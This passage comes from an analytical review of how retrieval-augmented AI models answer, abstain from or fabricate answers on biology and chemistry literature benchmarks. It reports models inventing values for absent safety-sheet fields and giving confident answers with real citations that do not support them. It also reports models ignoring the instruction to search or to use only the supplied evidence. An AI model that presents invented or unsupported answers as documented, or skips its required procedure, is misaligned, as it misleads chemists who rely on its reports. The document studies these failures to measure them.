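PaperQA2 answered 66.0 per cent of all questions correctly and chose "insufficient information" for 21.9 per cent. Its selective accuracy, which the paper calls precision, was 85.2 per cent. Nine people who had a biology doctorate or were working towards one took parts of the same test. They had about a week per quiz and could use any search tool except AI. Their accuracy was 67.7 per cent, close to PaperQA2's, but their selective accuracy was lower, at 73.8 per cent. They answered roughly 24 per cent of the questions incorrectly, compared with 12 per cent for PaperQA2.

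This comparison is somewhat unfair because the biologists received a bonus for each correct answer and lost nothing for a wrong one, so they had reason to guess. PaperQA2 was instructed to decline when the evidence was insufficient. Some of the difference in caution may come from those incentives rather than judgement.

The paper's results also contain a warning about tuning. Skarlinski and colleagues made most of their engineering changes with 147 of the questions and added the other 101 afterwards. They report that accuracy was about the same on both sets and conclude that the system was not overfitted. Selective accuracy, however, fell with all three of the answering models they compared:

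| Model in PaperQA2 | Accuracy, old questions | Accuracy, new questions | Selective accuracy, old questions | Selective accuracy, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 64.4% | 63.7% | 91.3% | 81.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.0% | 54.5% | 93.9% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.8% | 59.4% | 93.2% | 83.0% |

If accuracy holds steady while selective accuracy falls, wrong answers have replaced abstentions. With GPT-4-Turbo, the share of wrong answers rose from about 6 per cent on the old questions to about 14 per cent on the new ones. With the other two models, it roughly tripled. The new questions may have had more tempting wrong options, or the developers may have unintentionally tuned when the system abstains to suit the old questions. Either way, developers should measure how often an assistant fabricates on questions they didn't use to build it.

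The number of passages also affected the results. Accuracy was highest with five summaries, and selective accuracy was highest with fifteen. Skarlinski and colleagues had expected the reverse, reasoning that more summaries would raise accuracy, because the key passage is more likely to be among them, and lower selective accuracy, because more of the text is irrelevant.

These LitQA2 scores do not give a fabrication rate, because they pool the questions that have no answer with the far more numerous ones that do. The model may decline a question because the search missed the right paper, in which case declining was correct, or because it had the right passage and did not recognise it. A correct answer is also ambiguous. Skarlinski and colleagues note that the model sometimes finds another source that rules out the wrong options or makes it confident enough to guess. It could not use elimination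 to answer an open question, such as one about a flash point.

Commercial assistants can also change without notice. The team entered the questions by hand into Elicit, a literature search product, and got usable results for the first 147. The product's algorithm changed before they entered the last 101, and more than 90 per cent of its replies were then "unsure". An assistant may therefore become much more cautious or much bolder after a laboratory has tested it.

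In the same paper, Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to write encyclopaedia articles about human genes, whose names are as easy to mix up as those of solvents. During development, confusion between gene names was one of the two most frequent faults they noticed. They therefore had the summarising step record which gene each passage was about and carried that name through to the final answer. Expert graders later found gene confusion in only 2 of 171 statements. The paper reports no controlled comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown, but a chemistry assistant could easily track compound names or registry numbers in the same way.

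Graders judged that 13.5 per cent of the statements in the assistant's articles cited a source that did not support them, compared with 24.9 per cent in the matching Wikipedia articles. About half of the assistant's 23 unsupported statements contradicted their sources or went beyond them, while most of the rest were probably true but cited the wrong source. An assistant writing a long article has to leave out each unsupported sentence rather than decline once, which is harder to test than a single choice among a few options.

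### Newer scores on the same questions

LitQA2 dates from 2024, and models have changed a lot since then. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, gives newer scores that also separate wrong answers from abstentions. Librarian is a search tool for AI assistants. It uses a language model to write several queries for Europe PMC, a large database of life-science papers, and returns the sentences relevant to the question.

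The team removed the answer options from LitQA2 and kept the 91 questions whose source paper is available in full in Europe PMC. They told OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to answer from the retrieved evidence alone, or abstain if that evidence was insufficient, and GPT-4o judged the answers. They also ran GPT-5.4 without retrieval. They used OpenScholar-8B, a smaller model built for scientific literature, as an outside reference. The table shows the published scores from 2024 and 2026, converted to shares of all questions.

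| System | Form of the questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists, 2024 | Multiple choice | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| PaperQA, the predecessor of PaperQA2 | Multiple choice | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| PaperQA2, 2024 | Multiple choice | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| OpenScholar-8B | Open | 34% | 51% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 without retrieval | Open | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with web search | Open | 70% | 22% | 8% |
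| GPT-5.4 with Librarian | Open | 79% | 17% | 4% |

GPT-5.4 with Librarian has the most right answers, even though it faced open questions, which are harder to guess. PaperQA2 declined to answer in nearly two-thirds of the cases where it did not give the right answer. GPT-5.4 declined in about one-fifth of such cases with Librarian and about one-quarter with web search. Better retrieval therefore reduced the number of failures but did not raise the share in which the system declined. The comparison with PaperQA2 is only rough, because the question sets, formats and instructions differ.

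In the run without retrieval, GPT-5.4 answered all 91 questions, although its training had not prepared it for them, and got about 75 wrong. This result is hard to interpret because it is unclear whether the model was still instructed to use only retrieved evidence. If it was, it broke that instruction every time, since there was no evidence to use. If the team dropped the instruction, the result shows only that the model guesses freely when it isn't told not to.

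The same paper gives scores on four other parts of LAB-Bench, the 2024 suite of multiple-choice biology tasks that includes LitQA2. They cover database lookups, laboratory protocols, DNA and protein sequences, and the planning of cloning experiments. On average across the four parts:

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 73% | 15% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35% | 22% | 43% |
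| GPT-4o | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| GPT-4o with Librarian | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 35% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 with Librarian | 55% | 38% | 7% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had about the same accuracy, but GPT-4o gave over 50% more wrong answers. GPT-5.4 was much more accurate than GPT-4o but was wrong just as often, because it declined to answer less often. With Librarian added, GPT-4o declined more often and GPT-5.4 declined less often.

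The database questions come closest to a test with a missing answer. *EMBL AI Librarian* explains that they resemble direct database lookups, so passages from papers do little to help answer them. An assistant that stays with its documents should therefore decline more often once it has read those passages. With the passages, GPT-4o went from answering 47 per cent of the questions to 33 per cent, and its wrong answers fell from 27 to 15 per cent of all questions. GPT-5.4 instead answered slightly more questions, rising from 74 to 76 per cent, and its wrong answers rose from 37 to 40 per cent.

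These results do not establish that stronger models abstain less when the context is unhelpful. The scores with Librarian come from the public part of LAB-Bench, about 80 per cent of it, while the baseline scores cover the whole benchmark, so a change of two or three points may reflect the different questions. The context was also not proved to lack the answer to every question. Still, the results do not support the hope that a better model will learn to decline without being trained or told to.

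Another experiment in the paper treats missing evidence as a possible verdict. Its 419 claims concern interactions between proteins or other molecules in cells, and experts labelled each claim supported, refuted or uncertain. An existing system, ProClaim, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, has a separate classifier that decides whether there is enough evidence and starts another search if there is not. ProClaim agreed with the experts on 75 per cent of the claims with its original search and on 80 per cent with Librarian. A simpler program that gave a verdict after one reading reached 66 per cent with Librarian. Checking explicitly for enough evidence may explain part of that gap, but the two programs also differ in other ways. The scores combine all three verdicts, so a system could reach 80 per cent while labelling most of the uncertain claims as supported.

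*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaces LitQA2 with LitQA3, a set of 168 open questions, and reports accuracy but no longer reports abstention. Reviewers checked that each answer is in its source paper and that the question contains enough information to find that paper. On Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard, which the company's *Benchmarks* page dates to March 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro has the best LitQA3 score, at 85.1 per cent. The score does not show how many of the other 14.9 per cent were wrong answers and how many were refusals to guess.

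Other developers also use the old questions with the answer always available. For the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), evaluators gave models PaperQA2 as a tool and filled its collection with every paper that LitQA2 needs. Scores rose sharply compared with the run without documents, but the test never included a collection that lacked the answer. For comparison, Edison Scientific's *edison literature agent* tests Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 with no access to sources, to measure how much the models can guess. A laboratory's real collection is usually between these extremes, with papers on the topic but not always the one that contains the answer.

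### Forms with missing entries

A program that fills in a form from a document either answers or abstains at every field, so an evaluator can check hundreds of decisions per document instead of one. Chemists use these forms to turn prose into tables of reaction conditions, hazards or properties.

In an early example from 2023, Zheng and colleagues used their ChatGPT Chemistry Assistant to collect synthesis conditions for metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms. They instructed ChatGPT to work from the supplied text and to write "N/A" where information was missing or it was unsure. Either a person selected the relevant paragraphs, ChatGPT sorted the paragraphs itself, or an embedding search narrowed them down before ChatGPT sorted them. In all, they extracted 26,257 synthesis parameters for about 800 frameworks, with precision and recall between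 90 and 99 per cent. They also built a chatbot that answers synthesis questions from this data rather than from ChatGPT's training.

Those figures were impressive for 2023 and suggest that plain instructions against invention can work on short, well-chosen passages. But precision and recall do not give a fabrication rate, because neither counts the fields that a model correctly leaves blank. Suppose a table has 95 right entries and 5 invented ones, so precision is 95 per cent. The model invented half of the missing information if the papers lacked it for 10 fields, but only 1 per cent if they lacked it for 500. Later work on chemical text mining has the same problem. *From Generalist to Specialist* (Han, Wan and colleagues, 2024), a survey of chemistry models, cites models trained for such tasks with exact accuracy of 69 to 95 per cent, a measure that does not separate invented answers from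 other errors.

Grill and colleagues do report both error rates. They took ten recent safety data sheets from manufacturers such as BASF, Merck and Sigma-Aldrich and defined a form with 235 fields, from the product name to the transport rules. They had people check a reference version of every entry. In the prompt, they instructed the models to take each value only from the correct section of the sheet and to write "null" for missing information.

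The study, published in June 2026, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. All four models were released in 2024 or early 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones. Each model received the text of the sheets, and all but Llama also received the original PDFs or images of their pages. One of the three prompts contained only the instructions, another added worked examples, and the third asked the model to reason step by step before filling in the form. This gave 21 combinations of model, input and prompt.

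Each cell in the table below gives three percentages: accuracy over all fields, the share of present entries that the model missed, and the fabrication rate, which is the share of absent entries that the model filled in.

| Model and input | Instructions only | With examples | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, text | 82 / 15 / 13 | 79 / 18 / 17 | 84 / 14 / 11 |
| GPT-4o, text | 81 / 14 / 17 | 80 / 15 / 17 | 79 / 16 / 18 |
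| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, text | 78 / 15 / 20 | 79 / 14 / 20 | 79 / 14 / 19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, text | 70 / 23 / 26 | 71 / 22 / 26 | 66 / 25 / 28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, PDF | 73 / 22 / 22 | 74 / 20 / 21 | 73 / 22 / 22 |
| GPT-4o, page images | 76 / 18 / 22 | 77 / 16 / 18 | 76 / 18 / 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, PDF | 76 / 16 / 22 | 78 / 14 / 20 | 77 / 16 / 20 |

Even when instructed to leave missing fields empty, the models filled 11 to 28 per cent of them. They also missed 14 to 25 per cent of the entries that were present. Grill and colleagues do not report how many entries were absent. If a sheet lacked 60 of the 235 entries, the best combination would invent about 7 values per sheet and the worst about 17.

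The table shows little sign of a trade-off between missing entries that are present and inventing ones that are absent. With step-by-step reasoning on text, Gemini and Claude both missed 14 per cent of the present entries, but Claude filled in 19 per cent of the absent ones and Gemini 11 per cent. Llama was worst on both measures. A model that reads the sheet well seems to be better at both finding present entries and recognising absent ones.

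Reading the original files instead of extracted text increased fabrication, particularly for Gemini, whose rate rose from 13 to 22 per cent when the prompt contained only instructions. Adding worked examples did not help much, and it raised Gemini's rate on extracted text from 13 to 17 per cent. Grill and colleagues suggest this may be because models pay less attention to material in the middle of a long prompt. Another possibility is that examples with mostly completed forms encourage a model to fill in its own.

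Some of the errors counted as fabrication here may be less serious than making up a value. The prompt forbids values from other sections, so a model that copies a real value from the wrong section of the sheet makes an error. The rule about "null" is also incomplete. It covers only single values, such as a number or a piece of text, when information is "explicitly missing". It does not specify how to mark an empty list, although the first-aid part of the form consists entirely of lists. In the published example of a completed form, the list for protecting first-aid responders is empty, while the list for treatment contains the word "none". A model that treats these two cases alike would probably lose a point on one of them.

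A supplier's entry of "No data available" creates the same difficulty. A model could copy the phrase or write "null", and a chemist would accept either, but under a strict comparison with the reference only one would be correct. To measure the fabrication rate accurately, an evaluator should therefore use separate codes for fields that the sheet does not mention, fields that the supplier marks as having no data, and fields that do not apply to the product.

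The test used ten sheets with 235 fields each, or 2,350 fields in total. Grill and colleagues refer in one place to more than 50,000 extracted fields and in another to about 50,000 labelled fields on the ten sheets. These figures probably count repeated extractions of the same 2,350 fields, since running all 21 combinations would produce 49,350. A gap of two percentage points between prompts, such as Gemini's 13 and 11 per cent, could therefore come from a dozen entries on a few sheets. The gap between Gemini and Llama is too large to explain this way.

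In all 21 combinations, the listed accuracy is lower than the two error rates allow. In the best result, for example, if Gemini missed 14 per cent of the present entries and filled in 11 per cent of the absent ones, it was right on 86 per cent of the present entries and 89 per cent of the absent ones. Its overall accuracy should then be between 86 and 89 per cent, but the table lists 84 per cent.

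Grill and colleagues calculated each measure per section and then averaged across sheets, which may explain the mismatch between accuracy and the two error rates. Suppose one section has nine present entries and one absent entry, and the model misses three of the present ones. A second section has one present entry and nine absent ones, and the model fills in three of the absent ones. Accuracy is 70 per cent in both sections. The missed share is 33 per cent in the first section and zero in the second, while the fabrication rate is zero in the first and 33 per cent in the second, so each rate averages 17 per cent. A reader who saw only those averages would expect an accuracy of 83 per cent.

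Wrong values are another possible explanation. If the sheet lists a flash point of −10 °C and the model writes −21 °C, the entry is neither missed nor absent, so it may count against accuracy without appearing in either error rate. This is the worst kind of error for a safety sheet and should have a separate column. Grill and colleagues also report BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, but it is poorly suited to detecting wrong values because it scores two sentences that differ only in a temperature as almost identical.

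Grill and colleagues rank the models by a score that is 70 per cent accuracy, 20 per cent speed and 10 per cent cost, in which a missed hazard lowers accuracy as much as an invented one. In use, readers who find an empty field go back to the sheet, but a plausible invented value gives them no reason to. Grill and colleagues call false positives the most consequential failure and recommend that a person check the fields on hazards, first aid and protective equipment. None of the combinations reached the 90 per cent accuracy they consider necessary for unsupervised use.

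Some chemistry programs avoid part of the problem by using a fixed rule, rather than the model, to decide when the answer is missing. The pipeline in *Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Enable Scalable Chemical Source Classification in Metabolomics Workflows* sorts chemicals by where people encounter them. It looks for a description of each compound in Wikipedia and then in PubMed, a database of medical abstracts. If the name has no match, it tries five synonyms from PubChem. If it still finds nothing, it assigns a fixed label instead of a classification. This prevents the model from inventing a classification when the search finds nothing, but the model still receives pages that describe the wrong compound or don't mention where the compound comes from.

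*Librarian of Alexandria* (Grougan, Subasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes software for extracting chemical data. A language model first judges whether a paper is relevant, and the same or a different model then extracts the values. The user can choose a model for each task, so a laboratory could use a stricter one to judge relevance. But a relevant paper may still lack the property the chemist wants, and the extracting model then has to leave the field empty without help from the relevance check.

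## Chemistry experiments with no context, complete context and repeated search

Researchers can ask a model the same questions several times, changing only the context, to separate what it takes from the passages and what it recalls. A group at McMaster University and the chemical company BASF has done this for chemistry in three conditions. In the first, the model gets no documents. In the second, it gets the gold context, the exact passages the group's software used to generate the question. In the third, it searches a collection, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer.

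The score without documents measures what a model can recall or guess. The gain from adding the gold context measures how much the evidence helps when the model doesn't have to search for it. Errors that remain with the gold context come from how the model uses the evidence, or from faults in the questions or the answer key. The difference between gold context and repeated search is harder to interpret because several things change at once. With repeated search, the model has to find the passages, reads irrelevant text alongside them, and writes far more before it answers.

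### Building ChemComp

*Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues, 2026) presents ChemComp, a set of 1,188 chemistry questions. About a quarter need one fact, or hop, and the rest need a chain of two, three or four. The answers are short, usually the name of a substance or process, so writing style has little effect on the grade.

The group's software collected papers from ChemRxiv, a server for chemistry preprints, and cut the opening of each introduction into passages of up to 128 words. A language model trained to recognise chemical names marked the substances in each passage. GPT-4o then removed false hits and listed relations between pairs of substances, such as "dissolves in" or "catalyzes". The result was a network of 14,523 entities and 13,419 relations. To make a question, the software followed a path through the network in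 which every link came from a different passage. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote a question for each link, then merged these into a single question that didn't name any of the intermediate answers.

Chemists accepted only 5 per cent of the questions at first, and the group used their comments to revise its pipeline. In a random sample of 120 questions from the final set, the chemists rated 83 perfect, 25 good and 12 poor. Most of the poor ones had more than one valid answer. If 10 per cent of the whole set is poor, ChemComp has about 120 poor questions, and on many of them a model could be marked wrong for an answer that a chemist would accept.

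### Scores with and without the passages

Khodadad and colleagues tested 13 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two modes. The newest was GPT-5, from August 2025. The table separates reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, from the others.

| | No context | Gold context |
|---|---|---|
| All models, average | 34% | 66% |
| Non-reasoning models, average | 32% | 62% |
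| Reasoning models, average | 35% | 69% |
| Highest score | 45% (GPT-5) | 73% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking) |
| Lowest score | 25% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 53% (GPT-4o-mini) |

Supplying the passages nearly doubled the scores but still left a third of the answers wrong. The extra reasoning added seven points with the gold context and three without it. With the gold context, the models averaged about 74 per cent on one-hop questions, 64 per cent on two and three hops, and 60 per cent on four. Longer chains therefore explain only part of the remaining errors, since the models also missed about a quarter of the questions that needed a single fact from a supplied passage.

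Some of those errors are probably due to faulty questions. The 2025 version of *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues, had 971 questions, excluded any that every model had failed, and reported gold-context scores averaging about 75 per cent. The 2026 paper describes the same exclusion, but it seems to have kept some questions that every model failed, because its failure analysis uses questions that at least 14 models got wrong and its results table has only 14 entries. GPT-4o also got about 670 questions right with the gold context in both versions, although the newer one has 217 more questions. The judge changed between versions, so the two counts are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that most of the added questions are ones that few models can answer. A question that every model gets wrong may be very hard or may have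 a faulty answer key.

The same models did better on chemistry questions from HotpotQA, an older test based on Wikipedia, averaging 49 per cent without context and 79 per cent with it. The 79 per cent includes a score of 1 per cent for Mistral Large, probably because of a formatting failure, since that model scored 73 per cent on ChemComp. Excluding Mistral Large raises the average with context to 85 per cent. Khodadad and colleagues attribute the higher scores partly to the models' training data, which included Wikipedia but was less likely to include recent ChemRxiv papers.

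None of these figures measures how often a model used the passages. The models could answer 34 per cent of the ChemComp questions from memory, about half the share they got right with the gold context.

### How an answer goes wrong with every fact supplied

One published ChemComp question joins passages from two papers. The first passage is about carbonylation, a way to make carboxylic acids that usually needs toxic carbon monoxide gas, and it lists formic acid as a safer substitute. The second mentions that carbon dioxide can be converted into formic acid. The task is to name the process in which carbon monoxide is replaced by a substance described as the simplest carboxylic acid and a product of carbon dioxide.

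A model first has to use the second passage to identify the substance as formic acid, then search the first passage for the process in which formic acid replaces the gas. The answer is "carbonylation reactions".

With both passages in the prompt, a model could still misread them by stopping halfway and answering "formic acid", or by picking out "carbon monoxide", which is prominent in the first passage. It could also ignore both passages and wrongly name an industrial process it remembers, such as hydroformylation, which also uses carbon monoxide but makes aldehydes.

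Khodadad and colleagues looked for this difference in 50 questions that many or all models had failed. In 61 per cent of cases, the model had relied on the supplied text but chosen the wrong thing from it. In the other 39 per cent, it appeared to have used its own knowledge and gave an answer that is not in the text. This is the most direct evidence in either study that models depart from their documents, and they did so even though the documents contained the answer. The sample comes from medium and hard questions, so the 39 per cent figure does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

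The hop count can also overstate how many steps a question takes to answer. Another example is a four-hop question that asks for a metal-organic framework selective for oxygen over "the major atmospheric diatomic gas", then gives clues about membranes and graphene. A reader who knows that the gas is nitrogen can skip the clues and find the framework in one passage. Shortcuts like this may partly explain why scores fall so little between two and four hops.

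### Letting the model search

In the 2025 paper, Khodadad and colleagues noted that real systems gather context step by step and may find only part of it, and they suggested repeated retrieval as a third condition. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested that condition. The teams overlap, and they used nearly the same set of questions. The 2026 paper used 1,186 questions, under the dataset's earlier name, ChemKGMultiHopQA.

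The first search uses the original question and returns ten passages. The model then chooses between "retrieve" and "finalize". If it retrieves, it first writes a partial answer with what it has established so far, then a query for the next missing fact. At each later step it sees the ten new passages and up to two of the best from every earlier search. It can search at most five times. When it finalizes, it receives another prompt with instructions to answer strictly from the passages and cite them. GPT-5-mini judges the result.

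The study covers 11 models, counting the two modes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet separately. Their release dates run from February 2024 to September 2025.

| Model | No context | Gold context | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 73.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 39.8% | 73.3% | 86.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 37.5% | 68.1% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3% | 73.9% | 84.4% |
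| DeepSeek R1 | 39.0% | 72.5% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 56.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 71.7% | 80.9% |
| GLM 4.6 | 35.5% | 72.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 40.9% | 72.3% | 77.7% |
| Mistral Large | 32.3% | 72.6% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.1% | 53.5% | 70.4% |
| Average | 37.2% | 69.1% | 80.9% |

Every model scored higher when it ran its own searches than when it was given the right passages, with gains ranging from 2.7 points (Mistral Large) to 25.6 points (GPT-4o). This is surprising, because those passages contain all the relevant evidence a search could find and nothing from unrelated papers. Astaraki and colleagues argue that evidence is easier to use when it arrives in stages, each matched to the current step of the reasoning.

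A control experiment by Astaraki and colleagues suggests that most of the gain from repeated search came from structured reasoning. With the gold context, GPT-4o had written only the answer, about 10 tokens per question, compared with about 450 in the search loop. They therefore reran three models with the gold context and a prompt to split the question into parts, quote evidence for each part, and reason before answering. GPT-4o rose from 56 to 78 per cent, compared with 82 per cent with repeated search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 68 to 81 per cent in standard mode, compared with 84 per cent with repeated search, and from 73 to 83 per cent with extended thinking, compared with 86 per cent. Structured reasoning over the same passages produced about four-fifths of the advantage, and search added the remaining three or four points.

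Writing more text does not by itself explain those last points, since standard Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more in the control experiment than in the search loop and still scored lower. One possible cause is that the model receives the evidence in stages. Another is that the search returns many more passages than the gold context contains, and some may state the needed fact more plainly.

After searching, the models also gave wrong answers to an average of 6.7 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly without documents, ranging from 2.7 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1 per cent for Mistral Large. Astaraki and colleagues treat these errors as a fault, and they do reduce accuracy. But an assistant that stays with its documents should sometimes give up a remembered answer that the documents do not support.

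### Missed facts, distractors and failures to combine

For each run, a model judge compared the searches, the notes and the retrieved passages with the known chain of facts. The figures below are averages across the models and cover only the questions that each model had failed without documents.

| Fault | Accuracy with the fault | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed at least one hop | 49% | 78% |
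| The search fixed on a similar but wrong chemical family | 31% | 85% |
| The model stopped early on weak evidence | 62% | 74% (runs that stopped at the right time) |

Difficult questions probably cause both more faults and more wrong answers, so these gaps overstate the damage done by the faults themselves.

Searches missed at least one hop in 16 per cent of runs on average, ranging from 9 per cent for standard Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 29 per cent for GPT-5. The true share may be higher, because the judge is instructed to count a hop as found if the key substance appears in either a passage or the model's own query. A model could therefore get credit for searching for a name it recalled from training.

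In one such run, the chain went from coordination polymers through a particular helicene (a spiral-shaped molecule) to metal ions. The search returned nothing on the helicene, but the model still correctly answered "a coordination polymer". Astaraki and colleagues attribute the answer to parametric knowledge and call the result "hallucinated verification". A user would have seen a correct answer with real citations and no sign that evidence for the middle step was missing.

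GPT-5 fixed on the wrong chemical family in 11 per cent of questions, and Mistral Large in 24 per cent. Of the errors in this study, this is the closest to giving the flash point of tetrahydrofuran for that of 2-methyltetrahydrofuran. One question asked which class of ligands (molecules that bind to a metal) works alongside phosphorus compounds in tuning catalysts. The first search found a sentence that named both organophosphorus compounds and the correct answer, N-heterocyclic carbenes. Later searches added more text about phosphines, a kind of phosphorus compound, and the model answered "phosphine ligands", the partner that the question had already described.

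The most common problem was that the model failed to use evidence the search had found. In 87 per cent of wrong answers, the retrieved text contained the right answer, and in 59 per cent the search had also covered every hop. Abstaining would have been the wrong remedy for these errors, because the context held what the model needed.

Some answers in this category were graded harshly. One question about uranium asked for a field of study, and the model had retrieved sentences about "uranium chemistry research" and "actinide chemists". It answered "actinide chemistry" and was marked wrong. Uranium is an actinide, so the answer is broader than the key but not false, and the passages support it. The judge was instructed to reject a family name in place of a specific member. That rule is sensible for compounds, where "an ether" is no substitute for "tetrahydrofuran", but it means some answers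 counted as errors are true and faithful to the retrieved text.

The judge also estimated the share of statements in each model's notes that a passage supported. Astaraki and colleagues call this a sufficiency score, but it measures faithfulness, as defined earlier, rather than whether the context is sufficient. The table gives average accuracy at each level of support.

| Share of notes with support | Under 80% of hops found | At least 80% of hops found |
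|---|---|---|
| Under 40% | 30.6% | 66.7% |
| 40 to 60% | 50.6% | 78.1% |
| At least 60% | 66.5% | 85.9% |

Models tend to answer correctly more often when the passages better support their notes, but the association is weak. When the search had found most of the hops, models were right two-thirds of the time, even though the passages supported less than 40 per cent of the notes they wrote before answering.

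### Stopping and declining

A search loop needs a rule for when to stop. In *Stop-RAG*, a study outside chemistry, Park, Cho and Lee (2025) explain that every extra round takes time and money and may bring in distracting text. They say existing systems either run a fixed number of rounds or rely on confidence signals that poorly predict whether another search would help. Their method estimates the value of continuing.

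Another search has little value when the evidence is complete or when the collection does not contain the missing fact. The model should stop searching in both cases, but answer only in the first. Even with a controller that learns when to stop, the assistant still needs a way to report that it stopped without finding the answer.

Astaraki and colleagues do not describe an option for the model to say that the answer is missing. The model can retrieve or finalize, and finalizing produces an answer. An instruction to answer strictly from the passages might lead some models to decline, but the study does not report how often they did. The prompt for the control experiment forbids outside knowledge and tells the model to check that its quotations fully answer each part of the question, but includes no instructions for when they don't. The judge marks any reply that fails to name the expected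 substance as false, so an honest reply that the answer is not in the passages scores the same as a wrong guess.

ChemComp uses the same scoring. Khodadad and colleagues print the prompts used to build and check the questions but not those used to ask them, so the paper does not show whether models were allowed to decline. With the gold context, declining was never justified, because those passages contain the answer by design. Without documents, the results do not separate guesses from refusals to answer. Neither study can therefore give a fabrication rate, coverage or selective accuracy.

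The published numbers put an upper limit on how often the models declined to answer. Astaraki and colleagues count a stop as too early if the model made fewer searches than the question has hops and either missed more than a fifth of the hops or had support for less than 60 per cent of its notes. When models stopped too early, they still answered correctly 62 per cent of the time, so they declined at most 38 per cent of the time. They also answered correctly in 49 per cent of the runs that missed a hop, so wrong answers and abstentions together make up at most 51 per cent. The same models had failed these questions without documents, so recall alone is unlikely to explain all the correct answers. The models may not have needed the missing hop, or the retrieved passages may have narrowed the choice enough for a good guess.

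Standard Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped searching too early in 3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5 in 23 per cent. The paper lists 35 per cent for GPT-4o, but this conflicts with its description of GPT-4o as tending to search too long, and with its estimate of the accuracy lost, which implies that about 7 per cent of runs stopped early. Stopping too late mostly wasted effort, since runs that continued after they had enough evidence were right 73 per cent of the time, about the same as runs that stopped on time.

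The definition of an early stop omits the case that matters most for abstention. If a model makes two searches on a two-hop question, finds neither fact and answers anyway, the run counts as well calibrated because the model made as many searches as there are hops. An assistant whose collection lacks the answer would often search properly and find nothing.

### When the model already knows the answer

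Astaraki and colleagues also tested whether models follow the search procedure when answering from memory would be quicker. They took the multi-hop questions that each model had answered correctly without documents and looked at what it did after the compulsory first search. If that search had not covered every hop, a model following the procedure would search again before answering.

Nine of the other ten models complied on at least 91 per cent of these questions, and standard Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied on all 305 of its own. GPT-5 complied on only 68 per cent, stopping after one search with incomplete evidence on 124 of 390 questions. When it continued, it was as good as most models at finding the full chain. GPT-5 also stopped early on questions it could not already answer. Among those it had failed with the gold context, it was right about 64 per cent of the time when it answered after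 one search, compared with about 79 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Compliance here means trying to search, whatever the model does afterwards. Llama 3.3 70B complied on 98 per cent of its questions but found the full chain in only two-thirds of those attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most compliant model in the study, searched again and still lacked part of the chain in 29 cases. After searching, it got only about a dozen of all the questions it had known beforehand wrong, so it must have answered at least 17 of the 29 correctly without evidence for the whole chain.

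The dataset stores a separate passage for each hop, so a direct test of abstention would be fairly easy. An evaluator could supply the gold context without the passage that contains the final answer, tell the model that it may decline, and count how often it answers anyway. Removing an intermediate passage would be less reliable because a model may not need every link, as in the question about the metal-organic framework. A chemist would have to check the remaining passages, as with ChemLit-QA.

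## Chemistry benchmarks with ordinary retrieval

Three chemistry studies (ChemRAG-Bench, the LLM Playground and LabSafety Bench) test models on whatever passages an ordinary search returns. Some of those passages must have been irrelevant or incomplete, so the answer must sometimes have been missing. The researchers did not record when this happened, and their scores measure only how much the models got right.

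Accuracy still sets an upper limit on abstentions, as it does for repeated search. If someone also labels which questions had sufficient context, accuracy gives a minimum for unsupported answers:

right answers without support ≥ accuracy − share of questions with sufficient context

If an assistant gets 85 of 100 questions right but the context is sufficient for only 50, at least 35 of the right answers came from parametric knowledge or guessing. Comparing scores with and without retrieval is less informative because it shows only the net change. For example, if retrieval corrects 20 of the 100 answers and spoils 22, accuracy falls by just two points.

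### ChemRAG-Bench

In May 2025, Zhong and colleagues published ChemRAG-Bench, a set of 1,932 questions from four existing test sets. The documents for retrieval come from PubChem, PubMed abstracts, US patents, research papers, textbooks and Wikipedia. They tested eight models, ranging from small open ones to OpenAI's o1, with four retrieval methods and a fifth that combines the rankings from the other four.

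The table gives the average score of the eight models, without documents and with the five top-ranked passages.

| Test set | Questions | Task | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Chem | 303 | College chemistry, multiple choice | 56.6 | 58.6 |
| SciBench-Chem | 229 | Textbook calculations | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| ChemBench4K | 800 | Molecules and reactions, multiple choice | 31.8 | 34.9 |
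| Mol-Instructions | 600 | Molecules and reactions, open questions | 21.0 | 36.5 |
| Average of the four sets | | | 29.8 | 35.1 |

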